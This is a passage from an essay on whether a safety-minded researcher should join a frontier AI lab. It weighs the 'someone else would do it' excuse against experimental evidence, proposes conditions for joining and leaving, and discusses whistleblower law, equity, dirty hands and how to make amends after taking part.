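| Alone | 39.7% | About 40% |
| In eights, all at once | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In eights, in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| First in line, when deciding in turn | 43.3% | 76.7% |

People deciding alone behaved much the same in both rounds. In the groups, those who had seen the donation lost once were less willing to give up money for it again. Even people at the front of the line, who couldn't yet blame anybody in that round, mostly took the money the second time. When somebody earlier in the line had taken the money, about 95% of those who followed took it too.

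This shows that people act on the argument, but not that they use it as an excuse. Once another member of your group has agreed to the killing, your refusal saves no mice and costs you €10, so a consequentialist could take the money without deceiving herself.

To check for self-deception, Falk and colleagues paid 87 outsiders to estimate the chance that a participant's choice would decide whether the charity got its money. The outsiders' estimates were about the same as the participants', and both were far above the real chance of around 0.2%. So the participants weren't exaggerating their powerlessness, and if anything they had a better excuse than they realised.

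Another experiment by Falk and Szech, which Ziegler and colleagues mention, gives better evidence that people look for excuses. In a morally questionable matter, almost a third of the participants spent money to make their own choice less decisive. It is hard to see why they would do this except to feel less responsible.

None of these experiments reproduces George's choice. George's rival would do more harm than he would, whereas in the experiments the harm to the mouse is the same whoever agrees to kill it. The participants were also mostly students playing for €10, and agreeing didn't commit them to killing mice as a job.

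### Whether a norm removes the excuse

In *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling (2015) describes a large experiment in which people were more willing to do something if somebody else could do it instead, but only when they had no shared view of what was right. When they clearly agreed that an act was inappropriate, the thought that someone else would do it made no difference to their behaviour. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported the same pattern in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), where they call the argument that someone else would do it anyway the "replacement excuse".

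If this is right, the excuse should tempt AI researchers more than weapons chemists. Most countries have banned chemical weapons by treaty, and a chemist who made them today would know that other people disapproved. People who worry about AI disagree about whether a job at a frontier lab is a public service or a disgrace.

But Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm may not be enough. In their markets, five buyers and five sellers traded for profit, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. In one version, each person could make at most three of the fifteen possible trades, so anyone who held back saved some donations. In another, anyone could make all fifteen, so other traders could make any trade that one person refused.

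The last few trades gave the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share. When each person could make three trades, 32% tried to trade on those terms, and when anyone could make all fifteen, 83% did. Yet people judged trading about equally inappropriate in both markets. Most also said it was inappropriate to keep €1 for yourself instead of giving UNICEF €1.50. They seem to have knowingly broken a norm.

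Ziegler and colleagues also made up groups entirely of people with middling concern for the charity, and these groups traded just as heavily, so the trading was not just the work of a few greedy people. In another test, they showed some traders results from an earlier session in which many people had been active, and showed others results from a session with little activity. Traders who expected more activity from others traded more themselves.

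The two teams may have studied norms of different strength. Keeping a euro from UNICEF is a mild offence, and traders could watch others commit it round after round. But we can't tell from these results how strong a norm must be to remove the excuse.

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested whether merely mentioning the excuse changes what people do. They asked 2,414 Germans to choose between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more but caused much less pollution. Anyone who chose the flight had a chance of actually being paid the €25, and anyone who chose the train had a chance of triggering a donation to a climate charity. People who read that the plane would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose the flight than people who read nothing. Telling a third group only that both journeys would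 take place and that other people faced the same choice had no significant effect.

The excuse had a similar but less certain effect on buying an ordinary cotton shirt instead of an organic one, and no clear effect on buying apples from New Zealand. The results are preliminary, and the choices are much less serious than George's. But the people who read the excuse learned hardly anything that the third group hadn't, so the wording itself may have made the flight easier to choose.

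The opposite excuse had a larger effect. People who read that their seat might stay empty if they didn't take it were 12.1 points more likely to fly. So either belief, that someone else would take the seat or that nobody would, could lead people to choose the flight. A researcher can justify taking a safety post in the same way, by saying that the other candidates would do the work badly or, if there are none, that the work won't get done.

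### When a convenient belief is true

None of this shows that the replaceability claim is false. Even if George wants to believe in his rival because he needs the salary, the rival may still be real and as zealous as the older chemist says. Finding out requires evidence about the rival, which George's motives don't provide.

But the researcher's motives do affect how much she should trust her conviction that her replacement would be worse than she is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of this starts at 50%. If he would be worse, she has a 90% chance of becoming convinced of it. If he wouldn't be, she still has a 60% chance of becoming convinced, because she wants the job. Becoming convinced should then raise her estimate only to 60%. If she had no stake in the answer and only a 20% chance of being wrongly convinced, it should rise to 82%. If she would be convinced whatever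 the truth was, her conviction is no evidence for the claim, which still has a 50% chance of being true.

A true claim can also fail as an excuse. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who hid huge losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, Enron would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". He was probably right about both. A researcher who proves that someone else would take her job still has to answer the objections about doing harm and complicity.

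People who refuse can fool themselves too. A researcher may turn down a lab because her friends despise it, because she is afraid of failing there, or because she enjoys feeling superior to people who work there. She can tell herself that safety work at labs is useless, which is as convenient for her as the replaceability claim is for someone who wants to join. She can also use methods from Bandura's list, such as giving her refusal a worthy purpose, comparing herself with people she thinks sold out, and playing down the good she might have done.

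### Money and colleagues

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks labs will almost always change the people who join them. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she calls it a delusion for one newcomer to expect to influence a company of a thousand people with investors to satisfy. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she writes. She thinks joining labs made more sense when they were small, but that after ChatGPT their safety-minded staff lost whatever real influence they had.

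A commenter on the post, who took no position on whether people should join labs, put the psychological claim more carefully. The commenter said that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence others. The commenter also suspected that nearly everybody thinks they influence other people more than other people influence them. They can't all be right, because any influence one person exerts is influence someone else receives.

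Another commenter called Elmore's advice overstated and probably harmful if taken literally, and said the claim of inevitable corruption didn't match what they had seen of people at labs. They also thought the pressure to keep quiet was stronger among people hoping for jobs in AI policy. Elmore gives little evidence for anything as strong as "you will be corrupted". Zarkesh's letter supports her claim somewhat, since he says he noticed only after leaving Anthropic how far its thinking had shaped his own. But Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone while he held a senior job at Anthropic.

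The pull may not be limited to employees. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, another forum post, describes effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) expecting a lot of money to come from Anthropic. Its writer remembers standards slipping when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was funding the movement, senses them slipping again, and worries about being corrupted. If that is common, the researcher can't assume friends outside the lab are neutral.

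When someone asked Elmore whether less careful people would replace those who quit, she said it would make little difference, because she doesn't think the people there now are really helping. So she believes safety staff are replaceable, and uses this to argue for leaving. If she is right about the work, the earlier formula also favors leaving. If neither candidate would do any good or harm in the post, only what they would do elsewhere matters. With outside values of 5 for the researcher and 2 for her replacement, and p at 0.9, D is −3.2.

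According to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with Elmore, she responded "Sellout" when Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. This doesn't answer his arguments, since he could be paid well and also be right. It makes more sense as an attempt to create a norm. If Bartling is right, people stop using the replacement excuse when they clearly agree that an act is wrong, and public disapproval could help create that agreement. But it would also discourage people with good reasons for joining.

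### Questions to ask before accepting

The researcher can start by checking when she came to believe her replacement would be worse. If she told students last year that careful people shouldn't join labs, and changed her mind in the week of the offer, she ought to be able to say what she learned that week. The timing doesn't prove anything by itself, because an offer is also a good reason to think hard about the question for the first time. She should look at her old messages, since she may misremember what she used to think.

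She could also imagine an engineer at the lab she trusts least making the same argument. He says that his replacement would be more reckless and that he speaks up in meetings. If she thinks he is fooling himself, she has to find a difference between his case and hers that an outsider could check. Governments use the older chemist's argument too. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed halting arms sales to Saudi Arabia on the ground that other Western countries would happily step in with fewer scruples. Falk and colleagues, who quote him, suspect that such claims are often just excuses. Anyone who rejects the argument from Johnson but accepts it from a friend with a job to offer needs to explain why.

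She can test the claim by asking whether she would still believe it at half the pay. She should imagine the lab halving only her salary, since her own pay doesn't affect how good the other candidate is. If the lab halved everyone's, fewer people would apply and the claim might become less true. In the earlier example of a safety post, D is +3.2 if the replacement's work there is worth 4 units and +0.5 if it is worth 7. If she would say 4 at full pay and 7 at half, most of the case for accepting comes from her salary. She doesn't have to work for less, and the money can be a reason of its own, but she should then call it that, as George could when he thinks of his children.

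Before she asks the lab anything, she could write down which answers would make her decline, such as that the runner-up has a good record in safety research or that the team would hire both of them. If she can't think of any, she isn't relying on the replaceability claim, and she should look for her real reason. The experiment with the empty seat suggests a similar check, which is to ask whether she would take the post just as readily if nobody else wanted it. If she would, she isn't taking it to keep out a worse candidate.

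The researcher can also borrow a method from the experiments. Falk and colleagues compared participants' beliefs with those of people who had nothing to gain. She could give a few such people the facts without telling them what she hopes to hear. She could then ask how likely the lab is to fill the post without her and how good the other candidate would probably be. If they say 7 and she says 4, she should use a number much closer to theirs unless she knows something they don't. It is best to ask before she signs anything, and certainly before she owns equity in the company.

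If she is leaning towards refusing, she should question that answer just as hard. Did she think lab safety work was useless before she got an offer she was afraid to take? Would she accept her own argument from someone turning down a job at a government institute? Instead of imagining her pay halved, she can imagine that none of her friends will ever find out she said no.

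## Setting terms before accepting, and deciding when to leave

A researcher who still wants the job after asking these questions can set conditions before accepting it. She decides what work she will do, what she will be free to say and what would make her resign, and she gets the lab's agreement where she needs it. George could have asked for terms too, but he had hardly any other job prospects, so he couldn't have pressed hard for them.

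Setting conditions helps protect her integrity. Williams thought a person's commitments partly determine what she counts as an option. If she has already told the lab that she won't help automate AI research, she doesn't have to defend that conviction again whenever a rival company pulls ahead.

They can also improve the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she sees a 60% chance that taking the job does 2 units of good a year, compared with declining it, and a 40% chance that it does 4 units of harm a year. If she stays four years whatever happens, the expected total is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 16 = −1.6, so she should decline. If she would recognise the bad case and leave after one year, and makes no further difference once she has gone, the total is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = +3.2, so she should accept. If she took three years to leave in the bad case, the total would be zero. So being free to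 leave is worth a lot if she would leave early.

### Why former employees left

People who have left labs can help her decide what conditions to set. On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about the interviews, says the former employees knew AI was dangerous when they joined, but later lost trust in the companies and the people running them.

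Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, tried to change the company from inside. He found that its leaders listened well, said they agreed, and then did nothing. He describes the labs as running up a moral debt, because they gather power now by building something they admit is dangerous and promise to do good with it later.

Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. As he tells it, OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and portrayed its competitors as evil. Both concluded that they had to keep building more powerful systems.

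Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it came closer. He changed his mind when he discussed the next year's plans with the company's head of research and learned that some colleagues no longer expected governments to act in time.

Huxiu's summary fits some of the eight better than others. Coxon says his work at first felt much like any other mathematical research. Pamela Mishkin, who led economic research at OpenAI, was mainly worried about how painful the change would be for workers. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, later founded an independent auditor, AVERI, because he didn't think companies should audit themselves.

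David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his own departure in The Atlantic that same week. In three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for twelve model launches. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks is no longer good enough. He wants labs to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

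Robinson and Kokotajlo were describing how their company habitually worked, which a list of forbidden events might have missed. So when she joins, the researcher should also write down what she is relying on, such as managers acting on warnings or governments regulating in time, and when she expects to see it happen.

### The work and the right to speak

A safety researcher's job may change after she accepts it. Coxon recalls that people at Anthropic called themselves ants and would readily move to duller, lower-status posts for the mission. That is admirable in a way, but a safety researcher who shares this attitude could end up doing capabilities work without ever deciding to. She should list the tasks she won't do and ask the lab to agree not to reassign her to them.

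Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could say in public. The company must approve anything he publishes about his work there. He may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to defend the company and would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the public writing he wanted to.

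The researcher should also settle what she may say after leaving. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that by refusing he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and he kept the equity. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

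A more recent dispute concerns whom employees may talk to while they still work at a lab. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak saying that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job."

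OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company suspected them of passing model design details to an outside researcher, which they deny. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a new recruit who expects to work with outside testers can ask for a written list of whom she may talk to and what she may share.

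Wiblin argues that objections from staff are an important check on AI companies, because events often move too fast for legislation and many employees want to do the right thing. He complains that Anthropic promoted its draft federal law privately, which made it very hard for insiders to oppose. So a researcher who hopes to act as a check could also ask the lab to tell its staff what laws it is lobbying for.

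### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, legally protects some employees who report AI risks. It covers reports that a company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these developers must also send the person who reported a monthly update and give officers and directors a quarterly summary.

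The protection is narrow. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The act also mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so a capabilities researcher may fall outside it. An older California law covers every employee, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects reports of suspected law-breaking to the authorities or to someone senior at the company. Neither law would much help someone who wanted to publish an essay like Robinson's and keep her job.

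Congress has been considering a broader bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to rush his bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

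California's law may not last in its present form either. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override some state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's authors was rewriting it to override only the weaker ones. For now, the researcher should try to write into her contract whatever the law doesn't guarantee her.

### Money and equity

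She also has to be able to afford to leave. If she spends $6,000 a month and might need a year to find other work, she needs $72,000 in savings. She shouldn't keep it in AI shares, which could fall in value just when she has to resign. Carlsmith promised to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable both leaving Anthropic and seeing its shares lose value.

But he did accept shares, and a commenter on his announcement argued that someone who helps decide what Claude should be like should make sure he won't lose huge sums if he concludes that further training or release is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to take the shares for now, partly because he could donate the money, and partly because he valued security, freedom to change careers and being able to help his family. He said he would keep thinking about it and might give the shares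 up later.

Another Anthropic employee wrote that his equity had little effect on his judgement compared with the influence of his colleagues and his stable, high-status job. He may be right about his colleagues' influence, but as someone replied, people don't notice everything that influences them. An employee with shares may also be more persuasive inside the company, because she can say that a costly precaution will hurt her as much as anyone. But outsiders would have more reason to trust a safety evaluator who owned no shares.

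I think the objection is right about people who judge whether models are safe. Suppose such a researcher has $400,000 in shares that vest in four equal yearly parts. Eleven months into a year, resigning would cost her $100,000 that she would otherwise get within weeks. Donating the shares only partly solves this, since she may care a great deal about the charity. Carlsmith worried that if safety staff gave up equity and capabilities staff didn't, fewer good people would choose safety. A lab could avoid that by paying its safety staff the same total in cash.

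### A sample set of terms

Suppose the researcher accepts a post testing models for dangerous capabilities, starting on 1 March 2027. She could write down the following terms, get the lab's written agreement to the first two before she signs, and give copies to two friends who have no money in AI.

1. **Work.** I will test models and report what I find. I won't train models to be more capable or help to automate AI research. If my manager assigns me such work and doesn't withdraw it within 14 days of my written refusal, I will resign.
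2. **Speech.** I may publish my own views on AI without approval if I reveal nothing confidential. The lab will list the outside testers I may talk to. I won't sign anything that stops me from criticising it after I leave. If the lab breaks this agreement and doesn't put it right within 30 days, I will resign.
3. **Money.** By 1 March 2027 I will have a year's living costs in cash. I will take no equity, even if the lab won't replace it with salary.
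4. **Failed tests.** I will leave within 30 days if the lab releases a model, or uses it to develop other models, after the model has failed a test that the lab's safety policy of 1 March 2027 required it to pass.
5. **Weaker rules.** I will leave within 60 days if the lab drops or loosens any commitment in that policy to pause training or delay a release.
6. **Influence.** I will leave by 31 March 2028 if my team's findings haven't changed at least one safeguard or release date by the first of that month.
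7. **Assumptions.** I expect the United States to have binding limits on dangerous AI training by 31 December 2028. If it doesn't, I will decide again whether to stay.
8. **Renewal.** I will leave on 1 March 2029 unless I would accept the job, as it is then, as a new offer.
9. **Exceptions.** I will make an exception to terms 4 to 6 only if both friends agree, and only because of a fact I didn't know when I signed. "My replacement might be worse" isn't such a fact.

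The friends can check the fifth term by reading the lab's published policies. They can't check the fourth if the test results are confidential, so she would need a colleague inside the lab to hold her to it.

### How triggers fail

A promise to leave if the lab "stops taking safety seriously" is too vague to work, because she can always find somebody there who takes it seriously. A more precise promise, such as leaving if the lab fails a required test, won't apply if the lab stops running the test, so she should count dropping the test as failing it.

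Gradual change is harder to guard against. If a lab shortens its testing period from eight weeks to seven and then to six, a fixed review date in her terms at least makes her stop and compare six weeks with the original eight rather than with seven. Without one, she may be too busy to look. Robinson and his colleagues were so busy getting from one launch to the next that they had little time even to think about fundamental changes.

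The replaceability claim applies again every time the researcher considers leaving. Suppose George has taken the job, and a year later the laboratory moves on to weapons that are twice as harmful. On the earlier figures, he now does 8 units of harm instead of 4, and his rival would do 20 instead of 10. The value of staying is (−8 − 1) + 20 = +11, up from +5. So the worse the work becomes, the stronger his reason to stay, as long as the rival would still take the job. The researcher's reason to stay in a safety post also grows over time, because she gets better at her job while any successor would have to start from the beginning.

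A consequentialist could reply that she should stay if staying does more good, whatever she wrote two years earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has made a similar point about companies. He told Wiblin that if he ran one, he couldn't name in advance a capability level at which he would pause. His decision would depend on how good the safeguards were and, in unclear cases, on whether a pause would persuade others to act or just get laughed at.

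Resigning can be a mistake for the same reason. If the lab replaces a badly written pledge with a better one, or she is the only person who can finish an urgent test, leaving on schedule might do harm. The ninth term allows an exception in such cases, but only if she convinces two people who don't work at the lab. The first two terms allow no exceptions. If she is committed to not building dangerous AI, that is right, because her replacement's character was never a reason for her to build it. If she is committed only to reducing risk, she may want to let her friends make exceptions to the first term as well.

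## What is owed after taking part

A researcher may keep to her terms, resign on time and still have spent two years helping to build something dangerous. Even if she was right to take the job, because someone else in it would have done more harm, she may feel guilty. Philosophers disagree about whether that guilt could be correct.

### The politician who orders torture

The problem of dirty hands gets its name from the political theorist Michael Walzer's *Political Action* (1973). Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war, and who has often angrily condemned torture. When he goes to the colony to negotiate, the capital is under a terrorist campaign. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings that will go off within 24 hours. The politician orders the man's torture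 to save the people in the buildings, though he still believes that torture is always wrong.

Walzer thinks the politician is guilty of a moral crime even if he did exactly the right thing in utilitarian terms. He should believe that he is guilty, not just feel sad, as a soldier might about killing in a just war. His willingness to bear that guilt is the only evidence he can give us that he is a good man.

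In Walzer's terms, a justification denies fault, while an excuse admits it. When Hamlet tells his mother that he must be cruel only to be kind, he gives a good reason for what he is doing but still calls it cruel. Walzer thinks people usually talk this way when they break a moral rule for a good reason, which suggests they think the rule still applies.

A researcher who takes a capabilities post to keep out someone reckless could be in the politician's position. If she is right about the other candidate, Walzer could say that she was right to take the job but still wronged the people her models endanger. Lepora and Goodin say something similar about justified complicity. Walzer also thinks most of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, and the researcher gave up that right when she chose to take the post.

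A safety researcher's position may be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes how armed groups exploited the food and medicine that aid workers provided in refugee camps in the Congo. Jennifer Rubenstein says these workers have "spattered" hands rather than dirty ones, because they don't intentionally do harm and other people are the ones doing it. The term fits a researcher whose honest safety tests help a lab sell a risky model. She may have something to answer for, but she didn't set out to do wrong for the sake of a good result.

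### Whether an act can be right and wrong

Kai Nielsen calls the idea of dirty hands a conceptual confusion. He says that when every option is bad, you should choose the least bad one, and that you do nothing wrong by choosing it. You will probably feel guilty, he says, but that doesn't mean you are.

One answer is that "right" and "wrong" here belong to different standards. Morality forbids torture, but some other necessity, such as a community's survival, can override morality. This answer is consistent but may be false. Hanna Lévy-Hass, who survived the Belsen concentration camp, recorded an argument there with a professor who said the need to survive had replaced morality. She understood his view but thought it was wrong.

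I think a better answer keeps the conflict within morality. The prisoner has a right not to be tortured. The lives of the people in the buildings may outweigh that right, but they don't erase it, so he can still complain about what the politician did to him. On this account, the politician can make the right decision and still wrong the prisoner. This is less paradoxical than Walzer's own view, in which the whole act is wrong, but it still explains why the politician owes the prisoner something.

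In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris cites Stephen de Wijze's view that such guilt is more than a remnant of a primitive moral sense and shows that morality itself is fragmented. But guilt by itself is weak evidence, because people who survive a plane crash often feel guilty about the passengers who died, even though they wronged nobody.

### Useful guilt

Consequentialists can explain the politician's guilt without agreeing that he did wrong. R. M. Hare thought a good person will feel guilty when he breaks a useful rule, even if he is right to break it. Someone who felt nothing would break rules too readily, often when he should have kept them.

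Walzer replies that if the politician becomes convinced that he did nothing wrong and that his guilt merely has good effects, he will probably stop feeling it, or feel it only as a sort of superstition. Walzer adds that guilt is painful, so Hare is recommending that an innocent man suffer because his suffering is useful.

Railton's defence of Juan's love for his wife, Linda, doesn't extend easily to guilt. Juan's love is sincere even though he can also give a consequentialist defence of it, and he can love Linda without believing anything false about her. To feel guilty, though, the politician has to believe that he did wrong, and Hare says he didn't.

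### The lorry driver

People can also do terrible harm without choosing anything wrong. In his essay "Moral Luck", Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident will regret it, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams calls agent-regret, because he killed the child.

Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, places agent-regret between remorse and ordinary regret. As with remorse, only the person who acted can feel it, but it doesn't imply that he was at fault. The driver wants to apologise and make amends himself. If the parents received money from a common insurance fund, he would still feel that he owed them something.

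We would tell the driver that he has nothing to apologise for, but we would think badly of him if he had worked that out immediately and felt no worse than the bystanders. Williams says it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings. Sussman finds this exaggerated, because it is puzzling that the driver should reproach himself when nobody else should. He still concludes that there are good reasons to regard agent-regret as rational.

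Agent-regret suits a researcher who did careful work and couldn't have foreseen the harm it would do. The people who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback might feel it if their method sped up AI. If a researcher could have foreseen the harm but didn't look, she has reason for remorse. A consequentialist can accept agent-regret more easily than Walzer's guilt, because a person can feel agent-regret without believing that she did wrong.

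### The patient the doctor didn't save

Greenspan (1983) describes a doctor who can save only one of two patients who need him equally. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus thinks he ought to save each of them. She argues that a moral code is consistent if people could obey all of it in some possible world, according to a summary of her 1980 paper on PhilArchive. The doctor could have saved both patients if they had fallen ill in different weeks, so the two duties are consistent. His duty to the patient he didn't save was therefore real, and Marcus thinks guilt can be appropriate even though he couldn't have done better.

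Philosophers call what remains after such a choice moral residue. Sussman doesn't think the doctor did wrong, but suggests that she may owe the neglected patient an explanation. She might also have to listen to his anger without defending herself and try harder to help him in future. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) accepts that someone who justifiably breaks an obligation may owe an apology or compensation, but denies that this makes the situation a true dilemma. So people who disagree about whether the doctor should feel guilty can agree about much of what she should do next.

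Sussman also suggests that if he justifiably neglects one person to help others, that person's claim on him may be stronger next time. This could matter to a researcher who has stayed at a lab through several bad decisions. If she has set aside her objection to building dangerous models three times, each time for a good reason, she should want a better reason the fourth time.

### Regretting a risk that never came about

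Suppose a researcher helps a lab gamble with everyone's lives and nothing goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes two people who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2019) says that if luck of this kind matters morally, the driver who hits a child has much more to feel guilty about. The researcher is like the driver whose road was empty.

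The researcher can't feel agent-regret about deaths that didn't happen, but she can regret having put people in danger. If a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he has done something terrible even if the gun doesn't fire. She should feel remorse if the risk was unjustified given what she knew when she helped impose it. If she had good evidence that her work was making people safer, she can simply be relieved.

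Some people would judge a choice by its outcome. Williams imagines a painter, based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family for Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams thinks we will judge the painter differently depending on whether he does. Walzer considers a similar idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that a leader who has done something awful may stop feeling guilty once the good results arrive. Walzer thinks the leader would be relieved but no more justified than before. He says that "history has no powers of absolution," although the victims might forgive the leader.

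The researcher also learns less about the risk from a safe outcome than she might hope. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thought the lab was equally likely to be running a 20% or a 1% risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, the chance that the risk was 20% falls only from 50% to about 45%, so she has only slightly more reason than before to think the lab was careful.

### Hinton's consolation

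In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said he consoled himself with the thought that if he hadn't done his work, somebody else would have. Whether this thought removes his reason for regret depends partly on what regret is. Williams held that a person who regrets something thinks roughly "how much better if it had been otherwise". *Reasons for Regret* argues that in agent-regret the thought is "how much better if I had done otherwise". If somebody else would have done the same work just as soon, things would have been no better if Hinton had done otherwise, so he seems to have nothing to regret.

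But suppose a second lorry was close behind the first and would have hit the child a moment later. The first driver would hardly stop feeling agent-regret when he heard this. He still killed the child, just as Franz killed his victim even though Hans was available. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* holds that agent-regret requires a decisive causal role, so someone who buys a losing lottery ticket can't feel it, because the draw was outside his control. The lorry driver's role is very different, because he wasn't a bystander to the death, even though his being elsewhere wouldn't have saved the child.

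The fact that someone else would have done the work can remove the regret of having made the world worse, but not the regret of having done the harm yourself. In Hinton's case, it may not fully remove even the first regret. When people say that someone else would have made a discovery, they often mean some years later, and a few more years to prepare for advanced AI might have been very valuable. Hinton also called the thought that someone else would have done it an excuse, and an excuse in Walzer's sense admits a fault.

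Walzer has a test for this sort of comfort. Some firing squads load a few rifles with blanks so that no soldier knows whether he fired a real bullet. If the execution is just, Walzer sees no harm in sparing the soldiers some pain. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent, agrees to shoot for some overriding reason and then takes comfort in the blanks, he can't have held that belief very seriously. The same is true of a researcher who thought capabilities work was wrong, did it anyway and feels fine as soon as she remembers the other candidates. The test doesn't apply to Hinton if he thought his research was harmless when he did it.

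### Coxon's resignation and pledge

Jacob Coxon had more to make up for than a safety researcher would. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which models absorb vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He considered Anthropic's efforts sincere but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

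Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, joined Evan Hubinger in backing him publicly. Marks added that more senior employees of AI companies tend to be more worried.

On the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the blogger Zvi noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Someone who says a company is gambling with our lives has an obvious reason not to keep the money he made from it. The pledge also makes it harder to accuse him of warning the public only after securing his own fortune.

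But giving away shares isn't always repair. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and that about half its employees pledge shares through a matching scheme. Most of these people presumably think they are being generous with money they earned honestly. Coxon's pledge looks more like repair because he also stopped the work and said publicly what was wrong with it. The company's fund may do far more good than he can, but it can't make amends on his behalf, just as an insurance fund couldn't for the lorry driver.

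### Other ways to make amends

A former employee can disclose what outsiders cannot otherwise learn, such as which tests a model failed and what managers knew when they released it. Disclosure helps most when someone else can check it, and the law may not protect her if she publishes it herself, so she could start by telling a regulator.

Testifying is harder than writing a resignation letter, because she doesn't choose the questions. A legislator or a judge can ask what she built herself and why she stayed so long. If her work harmed particular people, she may owe them answers too. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law, which makes people pay for some of the harm they cause, and on restorative justice, which can bring them together with the people they harmed. The paper aims to find a way of responding to blameless harm that doesn't treat the person who caused it as a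 wrongdoer.

She can also work on remedies. Suppose George takes the laboratory job, and years later an army uses one of his weapons on a village. He could truthfully tell the survivors that his rival's version would have killed more of them, but that would be little use to them. He would be more useful helping their doctors treat them, since he knows exactly what burned them. Someone who has spent years training models could similarly help inspectors detect a lab secretly breaking an agreement to stop. This may be the most valuable thing she can offer. If she fears that AI will kill everyone, she has to offer it beforehand, because nobody would be left to make amends to afterwards.

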